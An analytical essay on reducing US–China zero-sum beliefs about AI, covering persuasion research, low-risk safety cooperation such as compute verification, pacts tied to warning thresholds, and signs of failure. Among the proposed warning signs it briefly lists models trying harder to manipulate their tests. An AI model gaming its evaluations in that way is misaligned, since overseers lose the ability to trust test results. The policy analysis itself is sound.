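The simplest way to reduce zero-sum belief is to explain why each side wants the deal. *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking* (Johnson, Zhang and Keil, 2018), an early report of the research behind *Win–Win Denial*, asked people to judge 12 everyday purchases and swaps. Without any reasons, 88 per cent thought at least one produced no overall gain. When the descriptions included the parties' reasons, only about 40 per cent thought so. People given the reasons were also less likely to think that a party had failed to benefit,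 by 0.77 standard deviations for buyers and 1.20 for people who swapped goods. These are large effects, but they come from comparing separate groups of about 100 online participants. The participants gave their judgements straight after reading the explanation, and it is not known whether the effect would last a week.

The reasons hardly had to be informative. Saying that a woman bought a shirt because she wanted it worked about as well as explaining that her favourite singer had worn one like it. This does no harm for a voluntary purchase, because the buyer probably does benefit, but it is more worrying for AI. If a minister becomes more optimistic about a treaty on hearing that China signed it because China wanted to, she has learned nothing about whether the treaty is good for her country.

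A second method is to show people what the other side actually believes, because people overestimate how zero-sum others are. The best evidence that such corrections can last comes from American party politics. In 2022, Joseph Mernyk and colleagues reported that Democrats and Republicans greatly overestimated each other's support for political violence. In one experiment, telling them the true figures reduced their own support for violence by about a third. In another, the correction still had an effect about a month later. Nobody has run the same test on zero-sum beliefs about AI.

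The method needs reliable figures, which may not be reassuring. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a study for the US Army War College, describes experiments by Kertzer, Brutger and Quek in which Chinese respondents saw American intentions far more negatively than Americans saw Chinese ones. Reporting those answers honestly could make an American official more suspicious.

Asking people to imagine the rival's point of view is riskier still. In the same experiments, it made Americans more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate, because they saw the American step as weakness. The data are from 2016, and Abbe suspects that Americans may now react more like the Chinese respondents. Abbe also cites a meta-analysis of bargaining studies, which found that taking the other side's perspective usually helped the person who did it,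 but produced joint gains only when both sides already saw the task as collaborative. In a simulated arms race, though, pairs in which both players took the other's perspective earned more together and had more peaceful outcomes.

Abbe therefore recommends seeking evidence about a rival's views and using it to test one's assumptions. An American negotiator who wants to know why China refuses inspections should ask several Chinese officials and read what they tell their own colleagues. If she only imagines herself in their place, she may project her own reasons onto them or fall back on a stereotype.

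General reminders about the situation don't seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments on the American and Chinese publics in 2020 and 2023. They prompted people to think about trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or how each side's precautions frighten the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

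Ranking priorities is more practical, because it changes what negotiators know about a particular deal. Each side lists the issues in order of importance and either exchanges lists or gives them to a mediator. In the invented talks over a joint safety test, the lists would show that both companies could gain by trading notice for secrecy. If each company also named its preferred institute, the two would learn that they wanted the same one. The psychologist Leigh Thompson reported in 1991 that when she had negotiators ask about the other side's priorities, or reveal their own, they understood each other better and reached better deals. But a negotiator can abuse the method by pretending to want a different institute and demanding a concession for giving it up. A mediator can make this harder by collecting both lists before either side sees the other's.

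The evidence on reassuring leaders about their own side's strength is mixed. Such reassurance removed the asymmetric zero-sum beliefs in Roberts and Davidai's experiments, but *The Damocles Delusion* reports that a sense of national power makes people see larger threats because they rely more on gut feeling. The paper's evidence includes experiments in the United States and China, a survey of Russian elites, and the language of American foreign-policy officials during the Cold War. A speech about America's lead in AI might calm one official and alarm another, so an adviser should test it before relying on it.

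### What has reached officials

Officials have taken part in very little of this research. The bargaining studies in the meta-analysis mostly used Western students and working adults. In the closest test, Lin and Ralston's message that China's infrastructure programme benefits everyone lowered the perceived threat among some groups of experts but did not reassure policymakers as a whole. Until 2020, the US Army's course at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to write down how each side sees itself and the other, but teaching the technique doesn't show that it makes officers more accurate.

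Party loyalty, which is strong among most ministers and senators, may be another obstacle. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* uses an experiment with 4,788 Americans to argue that thinking about another country's perspective increases support for international cooperation mainly among people with weak party ties.

Leaders also decide in groups. Kertzer and colleagues found in a large experiment that groups start with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals do, and change them less in response to new information. If the same is true of zero-sum beliefs, persuading a minister in private may achieve little once her committee has made up its mind. It would be better to give every member the evidence before the first meeting and have each write down an estimate.

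No one has shown that correcting a zero-sum belief can survive years of rivalry. Davidai and Tepper say future research still needs to find methods that last and work on a large scale. For now, a negotiator can use reasons and rankings to improve a particular deal, but shouldn't count on a leader still believing in the deal next year.

### Safety work that gives little away

Rivals can avoid much of the problem by choosing work that hardly affects who wins. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons, and an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

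The paper, published in April 2025, rates cooperation on verification and shared protocols as less risky than cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking a claim that somebody has made. Suppose American and Chinese engineers jointly develop a device that measures how much computing power a data centre has used to train a model. Both sides would learn how the device works and, once it was installed, whether the other's declared total was correct. Counting computations wouldn't teach either side how to train a better model.

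The main danger is that one side could hide a flaw in the device and use it to fake compliance. The engineers could reduce this risk by publishing the design and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors might also learn how a data centre is secured or which chips it uses. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, dealt with a similar problem by allowing only certified sensors with an agreed resolution and letting the country being observed inspect the aircraft before the flight. An AI agreement could likewise specify what the device records and let the host examine it before installation.

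Evaluations test for abilities that nobody has yet claimed a model has, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers try to get the best possible performance out of the model, and their techniques may be useful elsewhere. For example, instructing a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some products. A rival could also use a test of dangerous abilities to measure its progress towards building them. The test questions might reveal what a government knows about weapons or about weak points in its power grid, and a joint exercise could give the rival access to the model itself.

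Some evaluations don't carry these risks. The two countries could safely work together on tests for false or biased answers, or on keeping test questions out of training data, where they inflate scores. For evaluations of biological weapons risks, they could agree on how to report results while each kept its own questions secret. That would reveal less, but each side would have to take more of the other's results on trust.

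The paper compares the risks of the areas but not their benefits. An exchange can be low-risk because it achieves nothing, so negotiators should also ask what it would prevent. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, University of Technology Sydney, 2026) proposes cooperation on containing AI cyber incidents before they spread through other countries and shared software. America would not have to trust China, share its best models or slow down. The new incident channel could be used for this if both governments agreed on what to report.

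### Pacts that need no trust

Limits on development need stronger protection, because a side that cheats could pull ahead. Wagman proposes that the United States and China set aside their disagreements about values and agree on which warning signs should make both slow down. The signs could include AI doing much more AI research on its own, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities, and unusual jumps in computing power. If a sign appeared while safeguards were behind, both sides would slow or pause specific steps they had agreed on beforehand.

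Suppose the two governments measure the share of AI research tasks that models complete without human help. At 60 per cent, developers would have to report their control tests. At 80 per cent, they would stop training larger models until those tests met a common standard. These thresholds are invented, but a real pact would need numerical ones. Amodei has already written that AI is speeding up its own development, so a clause triggered whenever "AI accelerates AI research" might apply on the day of signing.

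An agreement also needs someone to take the measurements. Wagman points out that embedded evaluators can tell a company what is happening inside its own laboratory, but their findings don't assure a rival government. Perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make detection likely enough, and the consequences of cheating serious enough, that complying is the better choice.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a pact can survive a zero-sum belief, but only with much better inspection or much harsher penalties. Each player gets 4 if both hold back, while a lone racer gets 5 and its rival gets 0. A player without a zero-sum belief gains 1 by cheating, so the expected penalty has to exceed 1. If inspectors catch 40 per cent of cheats, the penalty itself has to exceed 2.5. For a player who counts half of the rival's gain as a loss, mutual restraint seems worth only 2, while racing alone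 still seems worth 5. The penalty then has to exceed 7.5, or 3.75 if inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats.

A penalty that large is hard to find. A government could threaten to cut off the rival's chips or to resume racing itself, but cutting off chips is a weaker threat if the rival makes its own, and resuming the race comes too late if the rival has already won. This is the best argument for early warning signs, since a rival caught cheating after two months has less of a lead than one caught after a year.

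### Keeping safety apart from trade

Safety talks that depend on trade talks can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. In August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If a tariff dispute shut down a channel for discussing AI incidents, each side would lose it when it was most likely to suspect an attack.

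Linking the subjects also gives both governments a reason to treat safety as a favour to the other side. If American negotiators think China badly wants the channel, they may hold it back to get a better deal on soybeans, even though the channel would help both countries.

*Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) describes how the G20 has tried to shield its work on AI from geopolitical tension. Turbov and colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that the bodies were arriving at similar priorities by different methods. Turbov recommends starting with shared problems, such as disease and cyberattacks, where the mutual benefit is easy to see. However, governments can agree on broad priorities without giving up much, and such agreement may not carry over to limits on the most powerful models.

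Linking safety to trade could also help. If a safety agreement would benefit China more than America, a Chinese concession on trade could even out the gains, which is essential when zero-sum beliefs are strong. The two governments could therefore negotiate safety and trade together but carry out the resulting agreements separately, with different staff, fixed meeting dates and a written promise that a trade dispute would not suspend inspections or warnings.

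### Objections and replies

A rival could exploit talk of cooperation by signing an agreement and secretly violating it while the other side complies, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Efforts to correct zero-sum beliefs could make this easier. Suppose a deal brings America 2 units of benefit and China 10, and America actually loses 0.3 for each unit China gains. The deal is worth −1 to America. If an overenthusiastic adviser persuades the president that the loss is only 0.1 per unit, the president will value the deal at +1 and sign it.

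The reply is to test whether a correction makes people more accurate, not just more hopeful, and to keep the safeguards even after attitudes improve. Rivals can also build trust in small steps. The political scientist Andrew Kydd used a 2005 model to argue that this can work for well-meaning states if the early stakes are low, but not too low. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival intends to cheat. If a step requires no sacrifice, so that honest and dishonest rivals would all take it, the chance stays at 50 per cent after the rival takes it. If every honest rival would take the step but only 30 per cent of cheats would, the chance falls to 23 per cent. Opening one real data centre to inspectors is therefore better evidence of a rival's honesty than signing ten declarations.

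Another objection is that safety work can make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models safer but also much more useful. Cooperating in areas like verification reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Refusing official cooperation wouldn't stop ideas from spreading, though, because researchers publish their work and collaborate across borders. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. Governments should therefore compare what a rival would learn from a joint project with what it would learn anyway.

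The hardest objection to answer is that a real incentive to race remains even after beliefs change. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that racing without safeguards gains a country very little, because AI leads disappear quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. But those figures compare test scores from a time when AI did much less AI research, and leads may last longer now.

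Where the incentive to race is real, governments have to change the payoffs. In Abraham and colleagues' model, being first was worth 10 and being second 4, so a country gained 1.2 by accelerating alone and lost 1 from the added danger. Suppose both countries could commit the winner to share medicines, computing power and other benefits, so that the prizes became 9 and 5. Accelerating alone would then gain only 0.8, less than the 1 lost, and each country would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, even if neither changed its mind about its rival. A winner with overwhelming power might not keep its promise, so the sharing would have to begin before either side had won.

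### Signs that an effort is failing

Some signs concern beliefs and others concern the agreement itself:

- Leaders give less zero-sum answers in questionnaires, but their organisations share no more than before.
- Leaders become more relaxed about everything a rival does, including its bid for a contract that only one of them can win. They have become more optimistic but not more accurate.
- One side supplies nearly all the warnings and findings.
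- News of a serious incident appears in the press before it reaches the channel meant for it.
- A party asks to raise a warning threshold shortly before its own models would reach it.
- Inspectors wait longer for each visit or find more rooms closed to them.
- Techniques from joint safety work turn up in a rival's products or weapons.
- Officials cancel safety meetings because of tariffs or Taiwan.

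None of these signs proves bad faith. An inspector may wait longer because a data centre has moved, and a quiet channel may mean nothing has gone wrong. The parties should agree in advance who will investigate each sign and what they will suspend if the explanation is poor. For example, if techniques leak from a joint project, the parties could stop that project but keep the channel for warnings open.
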